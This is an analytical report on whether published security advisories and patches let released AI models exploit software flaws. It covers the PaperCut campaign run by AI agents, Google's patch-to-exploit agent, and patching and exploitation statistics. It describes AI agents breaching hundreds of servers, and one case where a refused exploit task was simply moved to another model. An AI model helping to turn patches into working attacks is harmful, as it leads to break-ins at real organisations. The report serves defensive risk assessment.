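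Rebuilding old software was a large part of the difficulty. In a preliminary test on 60 CVEs, the best model installed only 32 of the programs, and the system then produced valid exploits for 16 of those. The 51% figure may understate how many of these flaws an attacker could exploit with the same models, because an attacker targeting a live server doesn't have to install anything. Without a copy of the software, though, the attacker has nowhere to test the attack unseen.

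### Is a rumour enough?

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy described a case in which attackers seemed to need very little information. He is a Cambridge computer science professor and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after a fix was opened for public discussion, his website began receiving requests that tested for the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories (quoted in Simon Willison, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days*, 2026).

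The flaw appears to be one in Cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers, that could let a visitor reach files outside the folder a site meant to share. OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August, the public proposal of a fix to 14 August and the corrected release to 20 August. For six days, anyone could read the proposed fix, but users had no official release containing it.

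Madhavapeddy also tried the search himself. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could therefore have used it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, but he switched to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did it, so Fable's safeguards did not change the outcome.

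His account shows that this can happen, but not how often. The speed of the probes is suggestive, but scanners routinely send similar requests to websites, so we would need to know how many his site received in the weeks before. The probes also don't show that the watchers used a language model, since a simple script could look for certain words in new patches and send a standard request. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026) independently confirms the flaw, the fix and Madhavapeddy's part in it, but not the probes.

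The test with his own agents has a different weakness. He helped write the fix, so he knew which details to include in a "rough" hint and could recognise a correct result at once. We would also need to see the same model try without the hint, because it might have found a familiar type of flaw in a small library anyway. Controlled tests do support the idea that hints help, since hints about the location of web flaws doubled GPT-5.5's success in *AgentCyberRange*. But they don't show that every rumour is as useful as this one was.

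### Does secrecy still buy time?

Security researchers call the private stage of coordinated disclosure an embargo. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda draws on his time leading security for the Go programming language to describe the traditional arrangement, in which researchers do maintainers a favour by reporting in confidence and expect a prompt response and credit in return. This protects users only if attackers don't learn of the flaw during the embargo.

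One side of the current dispute thinks patches, write-ups and hints increasingly help as much as a full advisory. Madhavapeddy argues that open-source projects must change how they respond to security flaws if a rumour is enough to produce an exploit. Metabase (2026), an open-source data software company, urges developers to treat reported flaws as already "out in the wild" and fix them immediately.

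The same side can point to the growing number of people who find flaws. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-transfer program rclone, says in a comment that Willison quotes that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. With so many people finding real flaws, some will probably find the same one and not report it.

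But the number of reports doesn't measure how often two searchers find the same flaw. In the Windows kernel study, more than one model found the same zero-day in fewer than a quarter of cases. Others may therefore miss a flaw for some time after one agent finds it, and an embargo could still protect users in the meantime.

A recent case involving PHP, the language behind many websites, supports both sides. According to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), the security firm Wiz used AI models to help find the first of several flaws on 19 August. Two months later, after a leak and an early announcement, another firm mistakenly published a video of its working exploit. The video revealed few technical details, but it helped others write their own proofs of concept sooner, and these were circulating more widely by 21 October. Until it broke, the embargo had apparently kept the flaws out of public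 view for about two months, even though AI tools had helped find one of them.

Some developers also try to delay attackers by publishing a patch without saying that it closes a security hole. The kernel experiment gives a rough idea of how much this helps. With the messages removed, Codex Max failed on 23 of the 56 flaws it had succeeded on before, but it also failed on 11 of them when the original test was simply repeated. Removing the messages may therefore have protected about a fifth of the flaws, and an attacker who tried several times would probably still succeed on some of those.

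Quiet fixes can also mislead defenders. Most people run a version of the Linux kernel that a distributor such as Ubuntu or Android has adapted, and each distributor has to copy fixes over from the main version. Pu and colleagues report that this often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, because someone has overlooked the patch. A message that plainly identifies a security fix would help distributors notice it but would also help an attacker's agent.

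The evidence therefore supports different rules before and after users can install a fix. Before then, details mostly help attackers, and the Cohttp case is a reason to prepare the fix in private and publish it with the release, even if fewer people can review it. Once the fix is available, a clear announcement gives users a reason to update, and a vague one would delay a capable agent only a little. Full write-ups and working exploits are harder to justify, because they cover the steps where agents still fail and most users don't need them to update.

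Developers only partly control how quickly a vulnerability gets a CVE number. Craig-Wood says that GitHub, which hosts rclone's code, used to assign one in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he has to publish releases marked "CVE-PENDING" in the meantime. An agent that reads patches can start work on the day of the release, while an organisation that waits for the CVE entry may not learn for weeks that it needs to update.

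## Have attackers used released models on newly disclosed flaws?

Attackers have used released models on newly disclosed flaws at least once, in the PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026, and two other cases from that year come close. The share of the damage due to the new information is harder to determine, because a real attack, unlike an experiment, can't be repeated without the advisory.

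A convincing case needs evidence that someone published new information about a flaw, that a model whose weights were already fixed received it, that the model helped produce a working attack, and that the attack did harm. Even then, the harm might have happened without the model, because criminals were exploiting newly disclosed flaws long before they had language models.

Let *D*(*m*, *d*) be the damage that an attacker does with model *m* and disclosure *d*, with a 0 in place of whichever the attacker lacks. The model contributes *D*(*m*, *d*) − *D*(0, *d*) after the disclosure and *D*(*m*, 0) − *D*(0, 0) before it. The disclosure therefore raises the model's contribution by

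Δ = [*D*(*m*, *d*) − *D*(0, *d*)] − [*D*(*m*, 0) − *D*(0, 0)].

Suppose an attacker with both the model and the disclosure breaks into 440 servers. The same attacker would have broken into 300 with the disclosure alone, and none without the disclosure, whether or not they had the model. The disclosure therefore raised the model's contribution from zero to 140 of the 440 servers. In a real attack, investigators observe only the number of servers breached with both, and have to estimate the other three numbers from circumstantial evidence.

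### The PaperCut campaign

Together, the two PaperCut flaws let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in, according to *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* by the security company Blackpoint. Blackpoint found the campaign while investigating a break-in at one such server. PaperCut runs with very high privileges on Windows by default, and its server usually belongs to the organisation's domain, the network of accounts and computers that its administrators manage centrally. An intruder who controls the print server is therefore well placed to attack the rest of the domain.

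GreyNoise had been watching the attacker's internet address since early July and published a detailed timeline, with times in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and both versions of the software |
| 31 August, 15:54 | The attacker compares the two versions and develops exploits |
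| 31 August, 16:09 | A new scanning tool identifies 462 potentially vulnerable servers |
| 31 August, 18:39 | The attacker runs commands on a real victim's server for the first time, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker gains full control of that victim's domain |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The last recorded break-in of the campaign |

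The first break-in came 3 hours and 55 minutes after the attacker created the workspace. The attacker eventually broke into at least 440 PaperCut installations. These belonged to 395 named organisations in 48 countries and to others that GreyNoise could not identify. Of the 440, 204 were in education, which probably reflects who buys PaperCut. The attacker harvested credentials from 280 installations and took deeper system secrets from 147.

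Full control of the domain was much rarer. GreyNoise counted it at 12 organisations, about 3% of those named. Its table by country lists none of the 12 in Australia, but its timeline places the first domain takeover there, so the true number may be 13. Some of the other 383 organisations may never have faced an attack on their domains, because the attacker left some victims alone for days after the first break-in. Successful takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to pass the access on to others or use it for theft or extortion, so the documented harm is unauthorised access and stolen credentials.

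The accounts differ on how much of this the AI did. GreyNoise describes hundreds of AI agents breaking into servers. Blackpoint recovered the attacker's working files from an openly accessible folder. In Blackpoint's account, a conventional automated program attacked up to 200 servers at a time, with as many as 100 rounds of retries. The AI appears to have helped work out why attempts failed, change the code and choose which servers to try again.

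One recovered file sorted 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 of them, the attack had reached its last step but the expected output never appeared. Another 60, which the file subdivided by reason, had run the attacker's commands but failed to create an administrator account. Later versions of the program dealt with such problems one by one, and a single fix to the way it connected to servers completed the attack on eight more victims. The speed of the 11 break-ins in 26 seconds therefore probably came more from parallel scripts than from fast reasoning by a model. The model would have helped by letting one attacker write, debug and keep repairing those scripts over a few days.

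A person was directing the work. The recovered notes, apparently written by an AI assistant, mention material "requested by user" and a long scan that the user interrupted. GreyNoise's researchers told SC Media that most of the tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. The attacker had also given the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they broke into nine installations in South Africa and five in Brazil, both on the list. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep four countries, including those two, off new target lists, which suggests that somebody was checking the results.

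Blackpoint concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation", which is a good reason not to attribute all of it to the model. The case is still relevant, because a model's hazard includes the help it gives to people directing an attack.

### Did the model predate the advisory?

GreyNoise says only that the agents used "a DeepSeek model" inside Codex. Blackpoint also gives no version, and says the files do not identify the model behind every change. Neither SC Media nor Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* identifies the version. The exact model and its release date are therefore unclear.

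The dates still make it very unlikely that the model had trained on the advisory. DeepSeek would have had to collect the text, train on it and release the result within the four days before the attack began. The attacker also had the advisory from the start, so the model need not have learned about the flaws in training.

Without knowing which version of the model the attacker used, nobody can look up what testers found when it came out, or give the same model the same task with the advisory removed. It is also unclear whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's own service, which the company could have cut off.

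### How much did the new information contribute?

The order of the attacker's work is the strongest evidence linking the exploit to the published material, and it connects them much more firmly than the dates alone. Blackpoint dates the earliest recovered activity to 31 August, when the attacker was still collecting PaperCut's notices and looking for the patched and unpatched versions. The files then show the attacker comparing the two versions, reproducing the attack in a private lab, and developing tools to attack real servers. The same attacker had been targeting products from five other suppliers since early July, but neither investigation found a working PaperCut attack from before the advisory. For this attacker, then, *D*(*m*, 0) was probably close to zero.

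Somebody was already exploiting the flaws when PaperCut issued its emergency patches, so the advisory did not create all of the danger, and some of the 395 organisations might have had intruders without it. This attacker could also have got a private exploit from someone else, but an attacker who already had one would have had little reason to spend the first hours comparing versions of the software.

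We also can't separate the advisory's effect from that of other published material. The attacker had the corrected software and searched for public exploits, and Blackpoint found that the project later used a PaperCut module for Metasploit when its own exploit proved unreliable. These extra sources are a serious problem for judging what this one advisory did, but a much smaller one for judging whether information published after a model's training made the model more useful to an attacker, because the patch and any exploits for these flaws were also new to the model.

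The hardest term to estimate is *D*(0, *d*), the damage that the same attacker would have done with the new information and no model. The speed of the attack is weak evidence of the model's contribution. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, attackers exploited a newly disclosed flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days, and five more groups followed within a week. An AI agent had found that flaw, but the article mentions no AI on the attackers' side, so a four-day delay is not unusual. Going from an empty workspace to a break-in in under four hours is more striking, but no one timed a skilled person doing the same job with the same documents. Blackpoint sees no new technique in the campaign and says the AI mainly reduced human effort.

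On this evidence, the attacker would almost certainly not have been attacking PaperCut on 31 August without the disclosure. The model also probably let the attacker reach more victims, or reach them sooner, than working by hand. If so, Δ is positive, but its size could be anything from a modest saving of labour to most of the 440 break-ins.

Broader statistics cannot supply the missing comparison, because a rise in exploited flaws is not evidence of which attackers used a model. Google's analysts say only that it is "possible" that AI is helping attackers turn disclosures into attacks faster.

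### An agent that looked for published exploits

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the DeepSeek agent mentioned earlier that searched for known flaws after its first attempts failed. A Chinese-speaking attacker sent the agent commands through Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attacker's whole workspace, including a record of the agent's session on 7 May 2026.

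The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 Langflow servers online and identified one as vulnerable. The attack failed because it needed a setting the server didn't have. The agent then compared how widely ten product families were used and looked through popular exploits on GitHub. It chose n8n, a program for automating routine work, partly because 258 users had bookmarked an exploit for it.

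China alone had 25,209 n8n servers. The agent sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three of those ran vulnerable versions, but the exploit also needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, which none of the three had. The agent scanned more than 50 other servers without finding such a form, and the recovered record ends there.

Both attacks in the record therefore failed. The confirmed harm came from separate manual work, in which the operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler and ran commands on 11 servers running another product. The operator may have used Codex to develop some of those exploits, since Codex's settings gave it access to the relevant folders, but Unit 42 recovered no conversations confirming this.

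The agent never got in, so Unit 42 goes too far in inferring that it has a working "end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". Unit 42 also infers that the agent failed only narrowly, because less carefully configured targets would have been open to it. This is plausible, since the agent had found real exploits and real servers running the right versions, but nobody saw it succeed against a weaker target. Unit 42 claims that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes, but an ordinary script can also check the version numbers of 40 servers in minutes. The investigators recovered no human instruction after the first task, though their records may be incomplete.

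This case is weaker evidence about new information than the PaperCut case. One of the n8n flaws has a catalogue number from 2025, so it may have been public for months by May 2026. Unit 42 doesn't give the DeepSeek version, and unlike in the PaperCut case, the dates don't rule out that the model had read about the flaw in training. The session does show an agent fetching other people's exploits and trying to use them on real systems without being told which flaw to pick.

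The same operator also maintained a program called 1DayNews, which collected disclosures of serious flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and sent alerts to Telegram. The program fed new disclosures to a model automatically, although Unit 42 doesn't trace any particular break-in to its alerts.

### A tool built to turn patches into attacks

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, in early September, Google's analysts had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported such a case. The analysts had found a server, left open to the internet, that held a set of cooperating agents called exploit_agent.

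The tool was connected to several language models, some of them running locally. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), it compared popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. This is much the same task as in the Linux kernel experiment, where an agent given only the code change reproduced 39 of 100 flaws. Google says attackers prefer this work to hunting for unknown flaws because the agent has far less to read, the Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports.

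The server also contained data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing back doors on websites. Comments in Russian labelled the access keys for the language models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". Google inferred from the victim records that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google says in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, with little qualification, that attackers' systems read software updates and build attacks "all without human involvement". Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology,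 more carefully described a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

Costello's wording fits the published details better. Help Net Security doesn't identify the model or any flaw that the tool attacked, or give the number of victims. The stolen data shows that someone broke into real organisations, but they may have got in using the password-guessing scripts on the same server, and the word "pilot" suggests a trial. Google may have logs that settle the matter. Outsiders can't check the connection between the tool and the stolen data until Google describes at least one patch, the exploit that the tool built from it and the victim.

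An automatically written exploit may also not work. After the PHP patches of 21 October, hundreds of proofs of concept that did nothing appeared online, and defenders had to check each one. A tool that writes and launches exploits around the clock could produce many such failures, so its existence is poor evidence that its exploits usually work. Google still expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

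### Which links does each case document?

Only the PaperCut campaign has evidence for all four links, and the evidence that the model was already fixed is indirect.

| Case | New disclosure | Fixed model | Working attack | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut | Documented: the attacker downloaded the advisory four days after publication | Inferred from the dates; version not established | Documented | Documented: at least 440 break-ins, with the share due to the disclosure unmeasured |
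| Unit 42's agent | Public exploits, not shown to be newer than the model | Not established | Attempted against two products; both attempts failed | None confirmed from the agent; the manual attacks did harm |
| Google's exploit_agent | Documented as the tool's purpose, without a named patch | Not established | Claimed by Google, without a published example | Stolen data on the server; the link to the tool is inferred |

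In all three cases, much of the evidence comes from a server that the attacker, or the attacker's agent, had left open to the internet. Investigators would have learned far less about a more careful attacker using the same methods. We therefore can't infer much from these cases about how common such attacks are, and the attackers in them may be less skilled than those who haven't been caught.

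## Does the hazard keep growing, or does patching offset it?

In the first eight months of 2026, patching probably did not offset the growth in publicly known flaws. Monthly disclosures doubled, and the latest large survey had found organisations taking longer to patch. It is harder to tell how much extra harm followed, because attackers use only a tiny share of published flaws.

### A stock of open flaws

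For a model with fixed weights, we can count the flaws that are public, that the model can exploit, and that some systems still have. Under steady conditions, this stock is

*N* = *λ* × *u* × *τ*,

where *λ* is the number of flaws disclosed each month, *u* is the share of them that the model can exploit with the published material, and *τ* is the average number of months that a system stays unpatched after disclosure. A flaw that half of the affected organisations have fixed counts as half a flaw.

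Suppose 100 usable flaws appear each month and stay open for two months on average, so that flaws close at a rate of half the open stock per month. With 100 flaws open, 50 close in a month while 100 arrive, and the stock grows. With 200 open, 100 close and 100 arrive, so the stock stays at 200. In general,

d*N*/d*t* = *λu* − *N*/*τ*,

which is zero when *N* = *λuτ*. A constant rate of disclosure therefore doesn't make the stock grow forever, because new flaws eventually only replace the ones that patching removes.

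Systems that nobody patches upset this balance. If a share *q* of systems never gets the patch, the stock after *t* months is about

*N*(*t*) = (1 − *q*)*λuτ* + *qλut*,

once the patched systems have reached their steady level. The unpatched part grows every month, even if nothing else changes, until owners start to replace the old systems as fast as new flaws affect them.

### What the figures for 2026 imply

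Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's account of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). For patching time, we can use the median of 43 days that Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports from the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches.

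The formula needs a mean, which is longer than the median because some organisations patch very late. If the same fraction of the remaining systems gets patched each day, the number still open decays exponentially and the mean is 43/ln 2, or about 62 days (2.04 months). We don't know what share of new flaws a given model can exploit, so the 1% used here is an assumption. The stock is then

January: 5,045 × 0.01 × 2.04 ≈ 103

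August: 10,740 × 0.01 × 2.04 ≈ 219

The stock would settle at these levels if each month's rate continued, but when the rate rises, the real stock takes time to catch up. If disclosures grew steadily between January and August, about 180 usable flaws would have been open in August, and the stock would have taken roughly another six months to reach 219 if the rate then stayed constant.

The table varies the assumed 1%.

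| Share the model can exploit | Basis | Stock at January's rate | Stock at August's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | Share of 2026 disclosures that Google saw attackers exploit | 24 | 50 |
| 1% | Assumption | 103 | 219 |
| 17% | Rough share of 2025 flaws with a published exploit | 1,750 | 3,720 |
| 51% | Share of CVEs that CVE-Genie reproduced | 5,240 | 11,160 |

The lowest figure covers only the flaws that attackers chose to exploit, and a model could probably exploit many others. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits and attacks, counted exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, or about 17% of a year's disclosures at January's rate. Some of those exploits were AI-generated code that didn't work. CVE-Genie's 51% comes from tests on real CVEs with the full public record available, but an exploit that works on a rebuilt copy of the software may still fail against a live server.

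The size of the stock is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 200. Its growth is much less uncertain, because the stock slightly more than doubles in every row as long as *u* stays the same. But *u* may change. A fixed model performs worse on software written after its training, which would lower *u*. *u* could also rise, because AI tools now find many of the new flaws, and half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's analysts think this largely reflects where researchers point their tools, but the flaws are just as useful to an attacker whatever the reason.

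Suppose 9% of systems never get the patch. At August's rate, and still assuming 1%, the number of open flaws on these systems grows by about 10 a month, and after 21 months it exceeds the roughly 199 on systems that do get patched. If owners replace the unpatched systems after five years on average, this number eventually levels off too, at about 580.

### How quickly do organisations patch?

Verizon's median of 43 days is up from 32 the year before. An increase of that size would raise the stock by about a third even with no increase in disclosures. To keep the stock at January's level despite August's disclosures, organisations would have had to cut the median to about 20 days.

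Two things suggest that the 43-day median understates how long patching takes. It covers only flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used in attacks, which organisations have the strongest reasons to fix quickly. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study also fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%, so the median probably covers only the repairs they finished. The data ends in October 2025, and patching may have sped up or slowed down since.

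The 43 days is a median. CyberScoop quotes Verizon's own wording, "median time". The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* incorrectly calls it a mean. If it were a mean, the two stocks would be only 71 and 152.

An exponential curve is too simple to describe the patching data. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, each covering one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detection to repair. This is shorter than Verizon's figure, probably because an organisation has not fully patched a flaw until it has fixed the last affected machine.

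If patching followed an exponential curve with a nine-day median, about 12% of cases would still be open after four weeks. In Qualys's data, 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two periods start at different moments, but many machines clearly take far longer to patch than the typical one. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, had no near-term prospect of repair, and the earlier example uses this 9%.

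Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but total cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still open at day 28 rose from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that human-run patching has reached a limit that more staff or tools cannot overcome. Qualys sells automated patching, and its own data gives some reason to doubt this conclusion, since patching got faster in 2023 and 2024 before slowing to its 2023 speed.

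The weaker claim, that patching slows down when there are more flaws to patch, is easier to accept. Verizon also attributes the slower patching to the number of flaws. The Center for Internet Security compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because reports are increasing while the capacity for repairs stays fixed. If so, *τ* depends on *λ*. If a team can install 100 patches a month and 150 arrive, its backlog grows by 50 every month and never levels off. The steady-state formula then underestimates the effect of extra disclosures.

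### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Over the same period, the monthly average for exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11.

If the totals include the zero-days, subtracting them leaves about 31 n-days in 2025 and 53 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate of n-day exploitation would have risen from 2.6 to 6.6. Because Google's averages are rounded, the true increase could be from a doubling to slightly more than a tripling. Google also suggests that n-days account for most of the growth, and those are the flaws for which published material can help an attacker's model.

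The larger supply of flaws could explain some of this. As far as Google could see, only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had been exploited. The share for 2025 was almost the same, at 0.21%, if disclosures that year ran at about January's rate. If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, they will exploit more of them in a year with more disclosures, even if they become no faster or more skilled.

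VulnCheck's broader data shows less growth. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities whose first known exploitation was in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. CVE publications grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

Garrity also counted the flaws attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures also appear to cover only half a year, because VulnCheck's annual data for 2025 contains 334 flaws exploited that early. Early exploitation therefore hardly changed while the number of CVEs grew quickly. This is consistent with attackers having limited time and already having more flaws than they can use.

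Google's and VulnCheck's findings may be consistent. Google's period includes July and August, when many more flaws were disclosed than in January. VulnCheck's list is also much longer, and one-third of it consists of flaws in website management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, so an increase in attacks on a few important products could be hard to see in it. Google's count of exploited flaws that it rates High Risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate.

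Neither count measures harm directly, because each exploited flaw counts once no matter how many break-ins it leads to. The two PaperCut flaws together led to at least 440. The counts for recent flaws will also rise, because investigators can take months to find evidence of exploitation.

VulnCheck (2026) found 884 flaws whose first known exploitation was in 2025. Of these, 320 (36%) had been public for more than a year. Flaws can evidently remain useful to attackers even after a patch has been available for a year, which supports including a long tail of unpatched systems in the model.

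### Has the time to exploit collapsed?

The most alarming statistics measure time to exploit, the gap between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first use in an attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has published the best-known series. The figures below come from Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws*, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

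| Period | Mean time to exploit (days) |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

A negative value means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) confirms the −7 for 2025. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives −1, but its Japanese edition attributes that number to Google's analysis of 2024, so the two figures are for different years.

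The mean can fall below zero only because it includes zero-days. Suppose attackers use zero-days 20 days before the patch on average and n-days 50 days after it. If 62% of exploited flaws are zero-days, the mean is about 7 days. If 80% are, the mean falls to −6 days, even though attackers use disclosed flaws no faster than before.

Zero-days rose from about 62% of exploited flaws in 2021–2022 to 70% in Mandiant's 2023 sample. The 2023 figure comes from matthewnichols (2024), *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, which lists 97 zero-days among 138 exploited flaws. Better detection may explain part of the increase, according to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*.

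However, the 8-point increase in zero-days cannot account for the whole drop from 32 days to 5. Attackers would have to start using n-days almost a year later than zero-days, on average, for that increase to lower the mean by 27 days. Mandiant found that nearly all the n-days in its 2023 sample were exploited within six months of the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. So attackers probably got faster at using disclosed flaws up to 2023, before most of the AI agents in this field existed. The negative figures since then mainly concern attacks that happened before there was an advisory for a model to read.

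The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, shows an even steeper fall. Its *Methodology* lists a median time to exploit of 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 days for 2022, and zero for 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports the site's forecast that the mean will drop to one hour in 2027 and eventually to one minute.

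Much of this fall comes from how the site groups the data. It includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation, about 1.5% of all CVEs, and sorts them by the year in their CVE number. Attackers had eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018 before the table was last audited in May, but only a few months to exploit one from early 2026.

This effect can be strong even if attackers' behavior never changes. Suppose that attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws disclosed each year, 40 on the day of disclosure and the other 60 at an even rate over the next eight years. Eight years after disclosure, the median time to exploit is 16 months, and 40% of the exploited flaws were exploited immediately. Four months after disclosure, the record contains only the 40 immediate cases and two or three others, so the median is zero and the immediate share is about 94%.

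The security company StackHawk (2026) acknowledges this bias but argues that it can only pull the average towards zero, not make it negative. That is wrong if some attacks begin before disclosure, because leaving out the late cases can then change the sign. If the 40 immediate attacks in the example had started an average of 30 days before disclosure, eight years of records would give a mean of more than two years, but four months of records would give a mean of about −25 days.

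The early years have the opposite problem. CISA's catalogue opened in November 2021, so a flaw from 2018 that attackers used at once could appear to have gone unexploited for three years if the catalogue gave the first recorded date. The Zero Day Clock uses another source of dates to reduce this error, but Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, still thinks the chart mostly reflects skewed data. He works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, and points out that hardly anyone tracked exploitation systematically in 2018.

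Jericho also objects that CVE records omit the date a flaw first became public. If a researcher publishes a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday, and the CVE entry appears on Friday, the flaw looks like a zero-day even though the attackers could have read about it. This could explain why the site counted 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89. The error matters for judging how new information affects a fixed model, because it makes attacks that may have used a disclosure look as if they happened before it.

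A fairer test gives every flaw the same amount of time to be exploited. Garrity's 31-day counts do this, and they barely changed. His other measure, the median time from publication to known exploitation, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But this median covers flaws of any age, and when disclosures grow quickly, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are new. The median would then fall even if attackers took as long as before to exploit each flaw.

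Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time for serious new flaws to enter CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 during 2025. Penligent notes that Rapid7 and VulnCheck used different sets of flaws and different standards of evidence, so Rapid7's 5 days and VulnCheck's 80 days can both be correct.

### Is AI helping attackers or defenders more?

Even without the Zero Day Clock, the evidence suggests that the hazard is rising. Disclosures have doubled, patching was already slowing before that increase, and Google has seen a large rise in the exploitation of n-days. The PaperCut campaign shows that an attacker with AI help can use an advisory within days.

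Attackers also often exploit flaws before slower organisations have patched them. StackHawk cites a Google analysis in which attackers exploited 12% of n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages must cover only the n-days that attackers exploited, since most disclosed flaws are never used. In Qualys's data, about a third of cases were still open after four weeks, so attackers had many targets left. Raj Samani, Rapid7's chief scientist, says that many of the incidents the company investigates still begin with known flaws that nobody had fixed, and that AI is shortening the time before attackers use them (Rapid7, 2026).

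One can accept that disclosures are growing and still argue that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, and an attacker could have found them privately. Once a defender finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, the flaw eventually disappears from most systems. The Next Web (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited the increase to AI discovery.

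Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws. He concludes that, for now, access to advanced models helps defenders more than attackers. Mandiant's investigators did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Verizon did find that exploiting vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years, but its data predates the surge in AI-assisted research.

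The Next Web's claim that exploitation "never followed discovery" is too strong, given the increase in exploitation that Google later reported. Google's figures do not show that AI caused the increase.

The two sides are partly talking about different models. If a model cannot find a flaw by itself, publishing the flaw lets the model exploit it. Patching gradually removes that added hazard, but it never makes the model less dangerous than if the flaw had stayed secret. If a model can find the flaw by itself, it could already exploit it, so patching reduces the hazard. The same disclosures can therefore raise the hazard from an older released model and lower it from a newer one.

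How long the extra hazard lasts depends on when the remaining flaws become public. Anthropic has reported 23,019 findings from its Claude models, more than two months' worth of CVEs at August's rate. Garrity could link only 126 of them to published CVEs. According to his *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), developers had released patches for only 27 of 1,611 tracked findings by 21 July. Garrity sees the small number of published flaws as a sign of hype. The small number could also mean that developers cannot repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, in which case many disclosures are still to come.

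## Does new pathogen data have the same effect?

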